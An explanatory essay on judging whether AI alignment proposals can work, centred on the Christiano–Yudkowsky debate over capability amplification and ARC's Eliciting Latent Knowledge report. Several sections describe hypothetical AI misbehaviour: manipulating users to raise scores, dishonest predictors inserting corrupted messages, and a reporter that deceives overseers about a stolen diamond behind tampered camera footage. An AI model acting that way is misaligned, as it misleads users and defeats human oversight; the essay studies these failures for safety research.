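# How to judge whether an AI safety approach can work before there is a proof or a working system

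## What is in dispute when people disagree about feasibility?

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems, including ones much more capable than today's, from causing serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, the search for ways to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users actually want. Researchers have proposed many methods. Some are ways of training a system, while others start from a mathematical theory of how a reasoning system ought to work, which engineers would later build on.

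Most AI safety proposals are for AI that nobody has built yet, so nobody can test the finished method on the finished system. Usually there is also no proof that the method would work or that it couldn't. Informed researchers still hold firm and opposite opinions about particular proposals, sometimes for years, and they act on those opinions when they choose what to work on and what to fund.

People who disagree about feasibility are disputing a *feasibility claim*, the claim that some version of an approach would do its job at a stated level of AI capability, cost and time. In practice, people tend to say only that an approach "can work" or is "doomed", and each listener fills in the capability, cost and time.

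### Five claims in one phrase

Suppose Ana and Ben are discussing a plan to have one AI system watch another and shut it down when it starts deceiving its users. Ana says the plan can work and Ben says it can't. Ana is thinking about whether a reliable watcher is possible at all, and she gives that an 80% chance. Ben is thinking about whether companies will have one in five years, at a price they will pay, that can also handle much smarter AI. He gives that a 10% chance. If they answered each other's questions, Ana might well say 10% and Ben 80%, in which case they agree on both.

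"It can work" can mean at least these five things:

- some design that does the job exists in principle;
- people can find it in time, before someone builds the AI that needs it;
- it is cheap enough that developers will use it;
- it holds for AI far more capable than today's;
- it is a better bet than the alternatives.

The easiest claim to grant is that an aligned AI system could exist in principle. The cryptographer Wei Dai, a frequent participant in online debates about AI risk, wrote in 2017 that efficient aligned AI systems almost certainly exist among all possible minds. He was still pessimistic because he expected them to take far more time and money to build than unaligned ones.

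Time became an issue at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first groups to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic. For years MIRI worked on "agent foundations", an attempt to define vague notions such as agency and optimization mathematically. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that MIRI has since moved away from this work, having grown pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Someone can share that pessimism about the deadline and still believe that the theory could eventually be found. Issa Rice's *List of disagreements in AI safety* describes a similar contrast among MIRI's critics. Rice's impression was that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the work fine but too slow, while others could not see how it would help anyone build an AI.

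Whether a solution arrives in time also depends on how many people look for it. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* that a big reason for his pessimism was that almost nobody was working on the obstacles he considered central. He called it "flatly false" that his pessimism came from thinking alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the existential risk from misaligned AI is "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks it could come down to 7% given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

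To judge the overhead of an approach, researchers often ask whether it is *competitive*, meaning that the aligned system is nearly as efficient as any other AI people could build. Christiano accepted in 2017 that alignment would add some overhead, but he didn't see why anyone should find it obvious that the figure was around 100% rather than 1%. He hoped the overhead would grow more slowly than the effort that goes into the AI itself, so that safety would take a smaller share of the total as projects get bigger. If the overhead grows in proportion to the project, that share never shrinks, and a developer who skips safety keeps the same advantage.

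People may also disagree about feasibility because they have different levels of capability in mind. In 2023 Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, said that people alive today might not be able to solve the ultimate version of the alignment problem, but that aligning the next generation of models was substantially easier. He later moved to Anthropic, and in January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Two months earlier, his Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger had published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Their views may be closer than these statements suggest, since Hubinger also wrote that most current language models are pretty well aligned, and Leike doesn't think the work is done. One would have to ask both about the same kind of AI to find out how much they disagree.

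Whether an approach is a better bet than its rivals can be a separate question from all of this. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that MIRI's theoretical program, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI. He put it at about 20%, assuming that little other alignment research happened. When he dropped that assumption, his estimate fell to around 10%, though MIRI's mathematics had not changed, because he thought that another direction, training AI to reason from human examples and feedback, would probably leave the theory little to add.

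A method must pass on existence, time, cost and capability to be useful, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives an 80% chance to existence in principle, and a 50% chance to each of the other three given that the earlier ones hold, ends up at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%. One person could therefore consistently hold both Ana's 80% and Ben's 10%.

*Safety Cases* (2024) is a precedent for keeping such scores apart. It rates sixteen arguments that a developer might use to show that a system is safe, with separate ratings for practicality (whether anyone could make the argument soon), maximum strength, and how well the argument extends to very powerful AI. No argument gets full marks on all three.

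### One design, every situation

The two sides of a feasibility dispute do not have the same job. Write *D* for all the designs that count as versions of the approach, and *S* for all the situations the finished system might meet. Then:

- The approach is feasible if there is some design *d* in *D* such that, for every situation *s* in *S*, *d* behaves safely in *s*.
- The approach is infeasible if, for every design *d* in *D*, there is some situation *s* in *S* in which *d* fails.

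A skeptic who finds a situation that is fatal to one design has ruled out only that design. The proponent can revise it, and to show that no version of the approach can work, the skeptic would also have to rule out the versions nobody has thought of yet.

For most technologies, a proponent can show feasibility with one success, as the Wright brothers did for powered flight. A safety method is different because it has to work in every situation. A system that behaves well in 999 situations and causes a catastrophe in the thousandth does not work, and a successful demonstration covers only the situations that came up in it. The proponent still needs only one design, but has to defend it in every situation, because a critic can refute any particular design with one bad case.

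The situations that count are those where a failure would be severe and hard to undo, so "every" needn't be taken literally. Soares said in 2017 that he did not expect the code of an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) to be bug-free or proven safe before it was worth running. How much assurance people should want about the situations that count depends on the decision they face.

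A skeptic can also avoid refuting an endless list of designs one by one by finding a single reason that applies to all of them. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, gave an example from statistics. Suppose a program learns from examples to predict one quantity from another. If the new cases come from the same source as the examples, mathematicians can guarantee that its error will probably stay small. That guarantee fails when the new cases are recognizably different, and no better algorithm can restore it, because two models can agree on every example and disagree completely on the new cases, with nothing in the available information to show which is right. Researchers call this kind of reason a fundamental obstruction. Restoring the guarantee requires changing the problem, for instance by adding an assumption about how the new cases relate to the old ones.

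### Evidence short of proof

People hold opinions of different strengths even when there is no proof on either side. A *credence* is how probable a person thinks a claim is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Odds make it easier to work out how evidence should change a credence. A credence of 0.25 is odds of 1:3, or one chance that the claim is true to three that it is false.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, then takes a very short form:

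new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a team tries a method on a small scale and it succeeds. If the full method is feasible, a success like this had a 60% chance. If it isn't, the chance was 20%, since small versions sometimes succeed for reasons that don't apply at full scale. The ratio is 60/20 = 3, so a person who started at odds of 1:3 moves to 3:3, or 50%.

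Several pieces of modest evidence can together change a person's confidence a lot. Three observations with likelihood ratios of 3, 2 and 1.5 have a combined ratio of 9, which moves the same person from odds of 1:3 (25%) to 9:3 (75%). Multiplying the ratios is only valid if the observations are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. Two researchers who both became optimistic after reading the same paper should therefore not be counted twice.

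In these terms, a proof or a working system differs from other evidence only in strength. A proof that survives checking is very rare for a method that doesn't work, so its likelihood ratio is huge. With a ratio of 1,000, odds of 1:3 that the method works become 1,000:3, which is above 99%. The remaining doubt is that the proof may contain a mistake or rely on an assumption that the real machine violates. Proofs end arguments because evidence this strong outweighs almost any starting opinion.

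The objection that nobody has proved a method works can be nearly worthless or quite damaging, depending on how likely a proof was to have appeared by now if the method is feasible. Suppose that chance is only 5% in a young field, and practically zero if the method is infeasible. The likelihood ratio for having no proof is then about 0.95, which lowers a credence of 25% to 24%. If thousands of people have worked on the problem for decades, the chance that a feasible method would have been proved by now might be 80%. The ratio is then about 0.2, and the same 25% falls to about 6%.

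### Christiano, MIRI and "messy" AI

In the mid-2010s Christiano, then at OpenAI, and the researchers at MIRI disagreed over whether anyone could align "messy" AI. Messy AI comes out of a broad automated search, such as the repeated small adjustments that train a neural network, so nobody designs its reasoning by hand. Christiano wanted to find a way to align the AI produced by whatever techniques the rest of the field was using. His main candidate, capability amplification, would combine many copies of a weaker, trusted AI into a stronger system. MIRI wanted to understand the principles of reasoning first and build something "principled" from them. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to an attempt to explain why Christiano and MIRI were pursuing different directions.

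Taylor looked for the intuitions underneath the research programs, because she thought people could more easily agree on how compelling a single intuition is, considered by itself, than on a whole program. She listed eighteen. Four were shared by both sides, including that a highly intelligent system can have worthless goals. Six supported MIRI's approach. One of these was that when a problem feels confusing, there is often a simple algorithm behind the confusion, and that a designer who hasn't found it can't give a good account of why the AI would do the right thing. The remaining eight were Christiano's. For example, he suspected that good reasoning might be as messy in its details as biology, and he thought that almost every technical problem is either tractable or impossible for a good reason.

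The odds form shows why that last intuition matters. If impossible problems nearly always have an obstruction that can be found, then a serious search that finds none is real evidence of feasibility. Dai rejected the premise because he expected aligned AI to fall behind for many untidy reasons, such as the cost of design and security, which a search for a clean obstruction would miss. The two men could therefore assign different likelihood ratios to the same unsuccessful search. Taylor objected that Christiano wanted a recipe that works on any AI technique, which adds another "for every" to the claim, when finding a single good AI system could be far easier.

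Taylor saw the two sides converging on one of the intuitions, that simple rules of reasoning carry over to tasks where nobody can quickly check the answer. When a commenter objected that "messy versus principled" was a false choice, she agreed and added that it was no longer obvious where the two sides actually disagreed. Her best guess was that they disagreed about whether the eventual solution would adapt generic AI algorithms or use purpose-built ones, which is a narrower question than the one she started with.

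The method relies on people describing each other's intuitions correctly. Taylor checked her account of MIRI's side with Soares. Without such a check, these descriptions can be badly wrong. In an older forum thread, *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, one commenter doubted that people can describe each other's intuitions reliably at all, after seeing a popular comment credit a researcher with a view he did not hold.

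In the same 2017 discussion, Dai worried that without easy ways to check ideas, such as controlled experiments or mathematical proofs, "human cognitive processes tend to diverge rather than converge." He was writing about philosophy and whether people could work out what they really value, and he offered politics and religion as examples but no data. His remark also fits feasibility disputes well, and Bayes' rule shows how people who reason correctly can diverge. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at odds of 1:1 that some method will work. A team reports that it hit a problem and patched it. Ana sees progress and assigns a likelihood ratio of 2, while Ben sees a method that keeps breaking and assigns 1/2. After three such reports, Ana is at 8:1, or 89%, and Ben is at 1:8, or 11%. More such reports would drive them further apart. An observation whose ratio they agree on could bring them back together,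 but such observations are scarce in these disputes. Rice complained that the arguments kept returning to the same few examples, such as humans and chimpanzees or the Go program AlphaGo.

Talking for longer has a mixed record. Many of Christiano's disagreements with MIRI were still messy and imprecise when he later gave an interview to AI Impacts, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. In *Hashing out long standing disagreements seems low value*, a participant from MIRI's side roughly estimated the hours spent trying to reach agreement with people at Open Philanthropy: perhaps 40 with Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead and 20 with Holden Karnofsky. The conclusion was that progress was possible, but that the older and more entrenched disagreements were not worth the time. In his 2017 exchange with Dai, Christiano remarked more than once that they were going around in circles, and finally suggested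 leaving the matter until his research was further along.

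## What does such a dispute look like in practice?

MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) contains much of what Christiano and MIRI disagreed about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, quickly wrote up his objections to capability amplification in March of that year, which he and Christiano had already discussed at length. The document includes Christiano's replies, each directly after the passage it answers. Neither man had a proof or a working system, so they had to use other kinds of reasons.

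### How capability amplification works

An AI system learns from a training signal, such as a score or an example of a good answer. A program can compute the signal for the board game Go, because the rules determine who won, and people can supply it for labeling photographs. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that neither source works for tasks such as setting economic policy, which nobody can do well alone or judge quickly. Developers tend to substitute something they can measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a powerful system may learn to raise that number by manipulating the users.

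Capability amplification builds the missing signal out of smaller tasks:

1. Start with a trusted person and a weak model. At first the model's answers are random, so the person answers easy questions alone and the model learns to copy those answers.
2. Give the person a harder question and several copies of the model. The person splits the question into subquestions, passes each one to a copy, and combines the answers.
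3. Train a new model to give the answer that the whole team would give, without splitting anything up. Researchers call this step distillation.
4. Give the person copies of the new model and repeat with harder questions.

Suppose a person wants to know the biggest risks in a hundred-page design document. The person can ask one copy of the model about the foundations and another about the budget, and those questions can be split again until each concerns only a few facts, so nobody has to read the whole document. After the next round of training, the model can answer the original question directly, and the person can move on to comparing ten such documents.

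The team that the model imitates grows very fast. If the person asks ten subquestions each time, then after six rounds of amplification the model stands in for more than a million short pieces of human work. The hope is that this is safe because the model only learns to answer as a trustworthy person with trustworthy assistants would, and nobody ever gives it a goal and lets it find its own way there.

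Christiano compared amplification with AlphaGo, which looks ahead through possible moves, trains a network to predict the result of the search, and uses the improved network to search better. Yudkowsky objected that the rules of Go give AlphaGo an outside measure of whether its play is improving. He imagined a network that plays better the longer it runs, but only up to a limit. Without an outside measure, training new networks to imitate its longer runs would never get past that limit. OpenAI drew the same distinction when it described amplification, writing that the technique behind AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, strengthens an existing training signal, while amplification has to build one.

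Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. The scheme therefore depends heavily on what a very large team of people can do when each has little time.

### Trustworthy parts, untrustworthy whole

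Yudkowsky's first objection uses the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and produces fluent Chinese answers by following written rules for rearranging symbols. As Yudkowsky reads it, the system understands Chinese although the person inside does not, and that person couldn't use the system to order the food they like. In the same way, thousands of decent people could each perform one small step of a computation that is planning something terrible. Christiano had once described his team to Yudkowsky as people who live for a single day and pass messages around without anyone seeing the whole picture, an arrangement Yudkowsky called a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

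This move is a *counterexample to a general rule*. One case is enough to refute the rule that a system of aligned parts is always aligned, but it can't refute a proposal that doesn't rely on that rule. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reject the rule too, and wanted to know what narrower assumption Christiano was relying on.

Christiano answered that misalignment comes from "specific optimization pressures" rather than appearing by itself. These pressures are processes that favor some kinds of behavior over others for reasons other than what people want. His plan was to begin with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. The Chinese Room is not a counterexample to this plan, but Christiano had not shown that anyone could carry it out. A critic in the comments under *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* on the forum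 LessWrong accused him of claiming that the pressure was gone. Christiano replied that removing it was the goal, and he named some ways it could come back, such as ideas spreading through the team of agents because they are good at spreading.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, another critique, describes another possible failure. Suppose the person sets many copies to work on a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan they like. Distillation then favors whatever wins approval fastest, and after a few rounds the helpers may be expert manipulators, although nobody intended it. The critique also objects to the phrase "preserving alignment", because a system is aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. For example, a spam filter is harmless while it can't affect which messages people send or receive. A new model could be as safe as the old one on the old tasks and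 still be dangerous on the harder tasks it was built for.

Some cases also support Christiano's side. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that companies do things no single employee could do, and that they usually misbehave only moderately. The commenter thought this was because executives have a rough view of the whole, which the one-day workers in Yudkowsky's example lack.

### Could one-day workers invent Hessian-free optimization?

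Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name something that Christiano's kind of system could never do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

Training a network means adjusting its parameters, often millions of numbers, to reduce its errors. If we picture the size of the error as the height of a landscape, the usual method, gradient descent, measures the slope and takes a step downhill. It does badly in a long, narrow valley, where large steps bounce between the steep walls and small steps make hardly any progress along the gently sloping floor. Measuring the curvature, which is how the slope changes from place to place, would show that one long step along the floor is safe.

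The complete table of curvature is called the Hessian. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, so the table for a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods find the curvature in one direction at a time by comparing the slope at two nearby points, so they never have to write the table out. Optimization specialists had studied this idea for decades before Martens (2010) adapted it to networks with many layers in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*.

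In Yudkowsky's challenge, each agent works for at most one day, starting out with arithmetic and able to reach algebra by evening. He picked calculus as the invention because he saw no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough to use in an engineering design, and he thought someone who doesn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with one. Either some agent understands calculus, which takes longer than a day, or the agents are carrying out the steps of an intelligent program they don't understand, in which case their good intentions have no influence on what it does. He wasn't sure that a system of one-day workers with an IQ of 90 would ever invent fire or the wheel.

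This is a *demand for a concrete case*. It is useful against a proposal stated in general terms because the proponent has to describe how the proposal would work in that case. Failure to answer shows that the proponent doesn't know how yet, but it doesn't prove that the task is indivisible, because somebody may still find a way to split it later. Even a good answer would have covered only this one invention.

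Christiano didn't offer a way to split the task. He wrote that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to "actually run the experiment", but on a different task, because machine learning in 2018 was far from being able to develop new algorithms.

Two commenters on LessWrong got further by varying the number of scientists and how long each one thinks. One, defending the scheme, asked whether 100,000 scientists who each think for a week, one after another, could match one scientist who thinks for a year. The other, a skeptic, admitted that they probably could, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one scientist with a week, unless they worked as "human transistors". Ten minutes is too short to absorb what the others have found out and add to it. By the end the two commenters had narrowed the question from whether the scheme can work at all to how long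 each person must think for it to work.

### A program that solves the cube and does something else

Yudkowsky also raised what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose a developer asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can easily run the program on a thousand scrambled cubes and count how many it solves. But the program might also use the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals, which the cube test would never reveal. The developer wants a program that does X and only X, but can test only for X. Each unwanted behavior, Y, would need its own test, and nobody can list every Y in advance.

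Like the Chinese Room, the Rubik's Cube program is a counterexample to a general rule, in this case that an output is safe if it passes every test of the task. The counterexample applies to any method that trains an AI only by scoring its results, but not to methods that also examine how the AI arrived at them. Yudkowsky didn't call the problem unsolvable, but he thought difficulties of this type could plausibly add two years to a careful team's work, while a careless team could simply train for X.

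He was interested in capability amplification because exact imitation would avoid the problem completely. A perfect copy of a decent person has the person's properties and no others. Christiano agreed but thought perfect imitation implausible and had never planned to depend on it. He wanted to handle the unwanted Ys in two other ways. In the first, *informed oversight*, a smarter system checks a weaker one and can see some of the weaker system's internal reasoning. The second, *reliability*, means finding situations where a system is likely to do something terrible, or proving that there are none. He called both hard problems but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.

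### How exact must the imitation be?

Yudkowsky still objected to relying on imitation, arguing that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program would need more ability to imitate the historical Go master Shuusaku so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference than to beat him. Similarly, a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate people exactly would therefore have to be extremely capable already, and a developer with no way to align it would still face the original problem.

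A less powerful AI could produce a rougher imitation, but its safety would depend on how the imitation differed from the original. Yudkowsky would consider a copy fairly safe if it were exactly like Christiano except for five IQ points. But if people knew only that they couldn't tell the copy from a human, it could have any property they are unable to detect.

There was also the question of cost. In an earlier conversation Christiano had suggested training a million different predictors of human behavior, in the hope that at least one would be honest. Where their predictions differed, the developers would ask a real person and discard the predictors that had been wrong. Yudkowsky calculated how long this might take in terms of odds and likelihood ratios. Suppose a dishonest predictor gives a one-in-a-million chance to corrupted messages that it hopes to slip in. It has to take that probability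 away from the genuine messages, so each time a real person's message arrives, the likelihood ratio for this predictor against an honest one is 0.999999. After a million checks the combined ratio is

0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

which is still very weak evidence. Odds of 1,000 to 1 against the dishonest predictor take about seven million checks. Yudkowsky doubled that number because some of a million dishonest predictors would get lucky. Each check uses one day of a person's thinking, so 14 million checks add up to about 38,000 years of human thought.

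A *consistency check* like this tests whether all the parts of a proposal can hold at the same time. It needs no experiment, and it can be decisive when the proposal is fully specified. Capability amplification was not, so the calculation ruled out only a compute-heavy version of one way to do it. Christiano replied that he had mentioned the million predictors only as one possible approach and had since become pessimistic about it. He also guessed that a small, fixed number of checks per bad predictor would be enough under plausible assumptions, and Yudkowsky added a note that he too might see a way to use less compute.

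### Is there one version that handles everything?

Yudkowsky's overall complaint was that he couldn't find any "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that would make the whole scheme work. When he raised one difficulty, he thought Christiano's answer made another worse. For example, exact imitation protects against hidden side effects but needs an AI that is already dangerous. Letting the imitated people think for a month instead of a day would help them understand the problem, but the developers couldn't collect enough training examples.

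Feasibility requires one design that works in every situation, but a proponent who answers objections one at a time may show only that each difficulty has its own solution. That would leave a gap in the argument, because a single design may not be able to combine those solutions. Similarly, numbers can satisfy any two of the conditions x > y, y > z and z > x, but not all three.

The complaint is a consistency check on the whole scheme, and it is weaker than the calculation about predictors because it rests on Yudkowsky having looked for a working combination and found none. How much that counts depends on how well he knew the scheme, and he warned readers that he might be criticizing his own "potentially straw misunderstanding" of it. Christiano's replies describe one combination: imperfect imitations, informed oversight, some method for reliability, and no million predictors. Nothing in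 the exchange proves that these conflict, but oversight, reliability and amplification itself were all unsolved. Someone who gave each of those three an even chance of working, assuming the others worked, would give the whole scheme a 12.5% chance.

### Christiano's reasons for going on

Christiano called the difficulties Yudkowsky raised legitimate and largely agreed with his account of them. But he couldn't see why Yudkowsky expected overcoming them to be about as hard as solving alignment from scratch.

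One of his reasons was that he felt he was making "continuous significant progress rather than being stuck". He accepted that the problems were difficult in that they needed work, but he didn't think they were difficult in the way that P versus NP is. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

A *report of steady progress* is evidence, since somebody who works on a problem every day notices things that outsiders miss. But people on doomed projects often feel they are making progress too. If 80% of researchers on feasible approaches would report progress and 60% of those on infeasible ones would, the likelihood ratio is only 4/3, enough to raise a credence of 50% to 57%. Outsiders also can't check the feeling, only whether particular problems have disappeared, but Christiano mainly mentioned that his thinking had become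 sharper and that he now preferred different techniques.

He also made a *comparison with alternatives*. He argued that most of the core difficulties in his approach would also arise in MIRI's agent foundations, so working on the theory first seemed to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". The theory might avoid them if it led to AI that didn't use large-scale machine learning, but he thought giving up such machine learning would be a very serious handicap. This kind of comparison can show where the next year of work should go, but not that capability amplification is feasible, because all the approaches may fail.

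Yudkowsky partly accepted the comparison. He wrote that he couldn't point to any MIRI paper that works to align an AGI either. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, even though he believed the scheme could not produce an aligned, powerful AGI unless someone already had an aligned superintelligence. He considered even one idea that squarely addressed a real difficulty to be a large and unusual accomplishment.

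### What would change their minds

Near the end Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in the proposal. Together, he said, his arguments were "something like a crux", a question whose answer would change his mind about the main dispute. He would have to believe all of these:

- Before unaligned AI destroys the world, people can build AI capable of learning the imitations, including imitations of whole teams of imitations.
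- The imitations keep the goodness of the people they copy, even though they are imperfect.
- Combined, they are capable enough for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to end the danger from unaligned AI, and the good intentions of the parts actually steer the whole.
- There is a way to trust one such powerful AI to imitate faithfully, or else to get faithful imitation out of many AIs that nobody trusts.

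He added that a method for untrusted AIs should need only about 100 carefully vetted people and should slow the system down by a factor of about 20, not a million. He would consider a scheme that needed millions of people only if it came with a political plan he found credible. He wanted to settle the technical questions first to keep the dispute from becoming one about governments.

Christiano thought the disagreement was already almost entirely technical. He didn't think needing a million people would necessarily doom the scheme, but he was stricter than Yudkowsky about speed. He considered even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed", so a version that met Yudkowsky's limit of 20 could still have failed his own. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible. He also agreed that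 amplification works only if a team can become more capable without introducing any harmful optimization.

These conditions are more useful than general optimism or pessimism because other people can work on them. By Christiano's own account, a proof that informed oversight is impossible would count heavily against the scheme. Showing that informed oversight works would still leave most of Yudkowsky's list unresolved.

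### Finding a task to test

Both men said that nobody had finished solving alignment, and they nearly agreed on what to examine next. Yudkowsky had asked how small agents could produce an understanding that none of them has, and Christiano described this as a disagreement about whether thinking can be split into parts. He proposed finding "concrete, simple tasks" on which their intuitions differed and testing them. Yudkowsky had already supplied a hard task, but Christiano didn't know which easier tasks Yudkowsky would also expect the approach to fail at, and the exchange ended without a list of such tasks.

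In October 2018 Christiano and colleagues tried the training loop on five artificial puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. A hand-written program split up the questions, so the experiment did not test whether people can split up real problems.

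Christiano had also made a forecast in the LessWrong comments. He saw a good chance that people could learn to break tasks like the design of Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without becoming human transistors, and he was optimistic about good demonstrations within one to two years. When a reader asked two years later, there were still no good demonstrations, and Christiano admitted that progress was much slower than he had hoped. He invited the reader to ask again in another year and to count a continued lack of progress as further evidence.

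Researchers have since tested the idea on people and on AI models, but as of October 2026 they still didn't know which tasks they could usefully split. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a test in which splitting helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about but missed whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

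## What can argument and counterexample settle on their own?

When Yudkowsky attacked capability amplification, it was sometimes unclear which version of the scheme he meant. Christiano later worked by stricter rules. By 2021 he was running the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new organization for alignment theory. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a long ARC report on a single open problem, describes the research as a game. A *builder* proposes a way to train an AI system, and a *breaker* describes a case in which it would fail. The builder then either shows that the case makes no sense or proposes something else. Nobody runs an experiment, so the game shows how far argument can get without one.

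### The diamond in the vault

Latent knowledge is information that an AI system uses internally but doesn't reveal in its output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows why this matters with the example of an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's *predictor* takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

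Most of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the footage. But the footage also looks good if a thief replaces the diamond with a fake or puts a picture in front of the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the fact that the camera no longer shows the real room. People would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there and get an honest answer.

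The builder first proposes attaching a *reporter*, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. The developers train it on simple scenes, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can see what happened, and they reward the answers people would give. They hope it will still answer honestly when the scenes are too complicated for people to judge.

The breaker has to describe a possible situation in which this goes wrong. Suppose the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, but with different variables. The predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, while people have one variable for where the diamond is. An honest reporter, called the *direct translator*, would look through the points, find the diamond and say where it is. The breaker then describes a second reporter, the *human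 simulator*, which looks only at the actions and the predicted footage and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| | Theft in plain view (training) | Theft behind a faked picture |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | "The diamond is gone." | "The diamond is gone." |
| Human simulator | "The diamond is gone." | "The diamond is still there." |

Both reporters get every training question right, so we can't tell them apart using the training data. If people mislabel even one scene, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

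To repair the strategy, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, checks for those, finds nothing and decides that all is well. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

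So the breaker improves the simulator to check for all hundred flaws, as a very thorough person would. The improved simulator also passes the new training, because the operator can only use tricks that people understand. Later the AI might find a trick that depends on physics nobody knows, such as an odd property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. The thorough simulator would not report this tampering, though the direct translator would.

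The builder can reply by proposing AI assistants that teach people until they understand whatever the predictor has learned. The breaker then describes a case where those assistants cost more to train than the predictor. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does may well cost more to train than one that only predicts the fold. The authors count this as a failure because they want a solution that adds little to the cost of the unsafe system.

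### One argument against many designs

After better training data failed, the builder tried penalties that would favor the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers. One idea is to penalize complexity. The direct translator ought to be simpler because it is more like a dictionary, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think.

The breaker responds by imagining a bigger predictor. Say the human simulator takes a million lines of code, and the translator takes one line for every ten variables in the predictor. With a million variables, the translator takes 100,000 lines and is shorter than the simulator. With a hundred million, it takes ten million lines and is longer, because the simulator's length depends only on people and hasn't changed. Different numbers would change where the crossover happens, but a large enough predictor would still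 make the translator longer.

Christiano and colleagues didn't specify the complexity penalty because they thought essentially every version would fail in the same way. A case like this applies to a whole family of designs, much like the fundamental obstruction in Taylor's statistics example.

A penalty on computing time did better. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so the translator might take less time to look up the answer than the simulator takes to reason it out. The breaker could still describe a world where the simulator's reasoning is easy. But *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doesn't rule out finding training questions hard enough to give the honest translator a lasting advantage, and it leaves this as an open lead.

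### What a counterexample refutes

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests the claim that a strategy works however the predictor reasons. One possible predictor that defeats the strategy is enough to refute that claim, "regardless of how likely that is". The report says that a real model would be much messier than a Bayes net, but that real models will probably do some reasoning of that kind. It also says that it would be strange if a method worked on every messy model and failed on a tidy one.

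"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" accepts only clear failures as counterexamples, to keep the game from turning into a debate about the nature of knowledge. The model has to understand the question, its answer has to be plainly wrong, and it has to "know" that the answer is wrong. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a fair case, but replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is not, because people might reasonably disagree about whether that is theft.

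A counterexample is still only as strong as the claim that it could happen. The authors call it plausible that the assistants would need more resources than the predictor, but they concede that a builder could defeat the counterexample by showing that people can learn anything training can find with similar resources. Nobody had shown whether this was true.

In the comments under the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, one reader proposed measuring how far the AI's picture of the world is from anything people would recognize, and treating distant states as suspicious. Another offered the counterexample of a camera connected to a box that simulates exactly what people expect to see, which would make the distance zero. The first objected that the AI would gain nothing by building such a box, since an honest state earns the same reward. The second replied that harder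 tasks make honest success more difficult without making it harder to fake. The second reader ended up doubting that the approach could work in the worst case, but was "not at all confident". Careful argument on both sides had left them with a judgment about what is plausible.

Failing to find a counterexample proves less than finding one, because the strategy may be sound or the breakers may have missed something. Christiano and colleagues would treat a strategy with no known counterexample as ready for testing in practice. The other result they hoped for was a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and makes the whole goal look doubtful, though this wouldn't prove that the goal is impossible.

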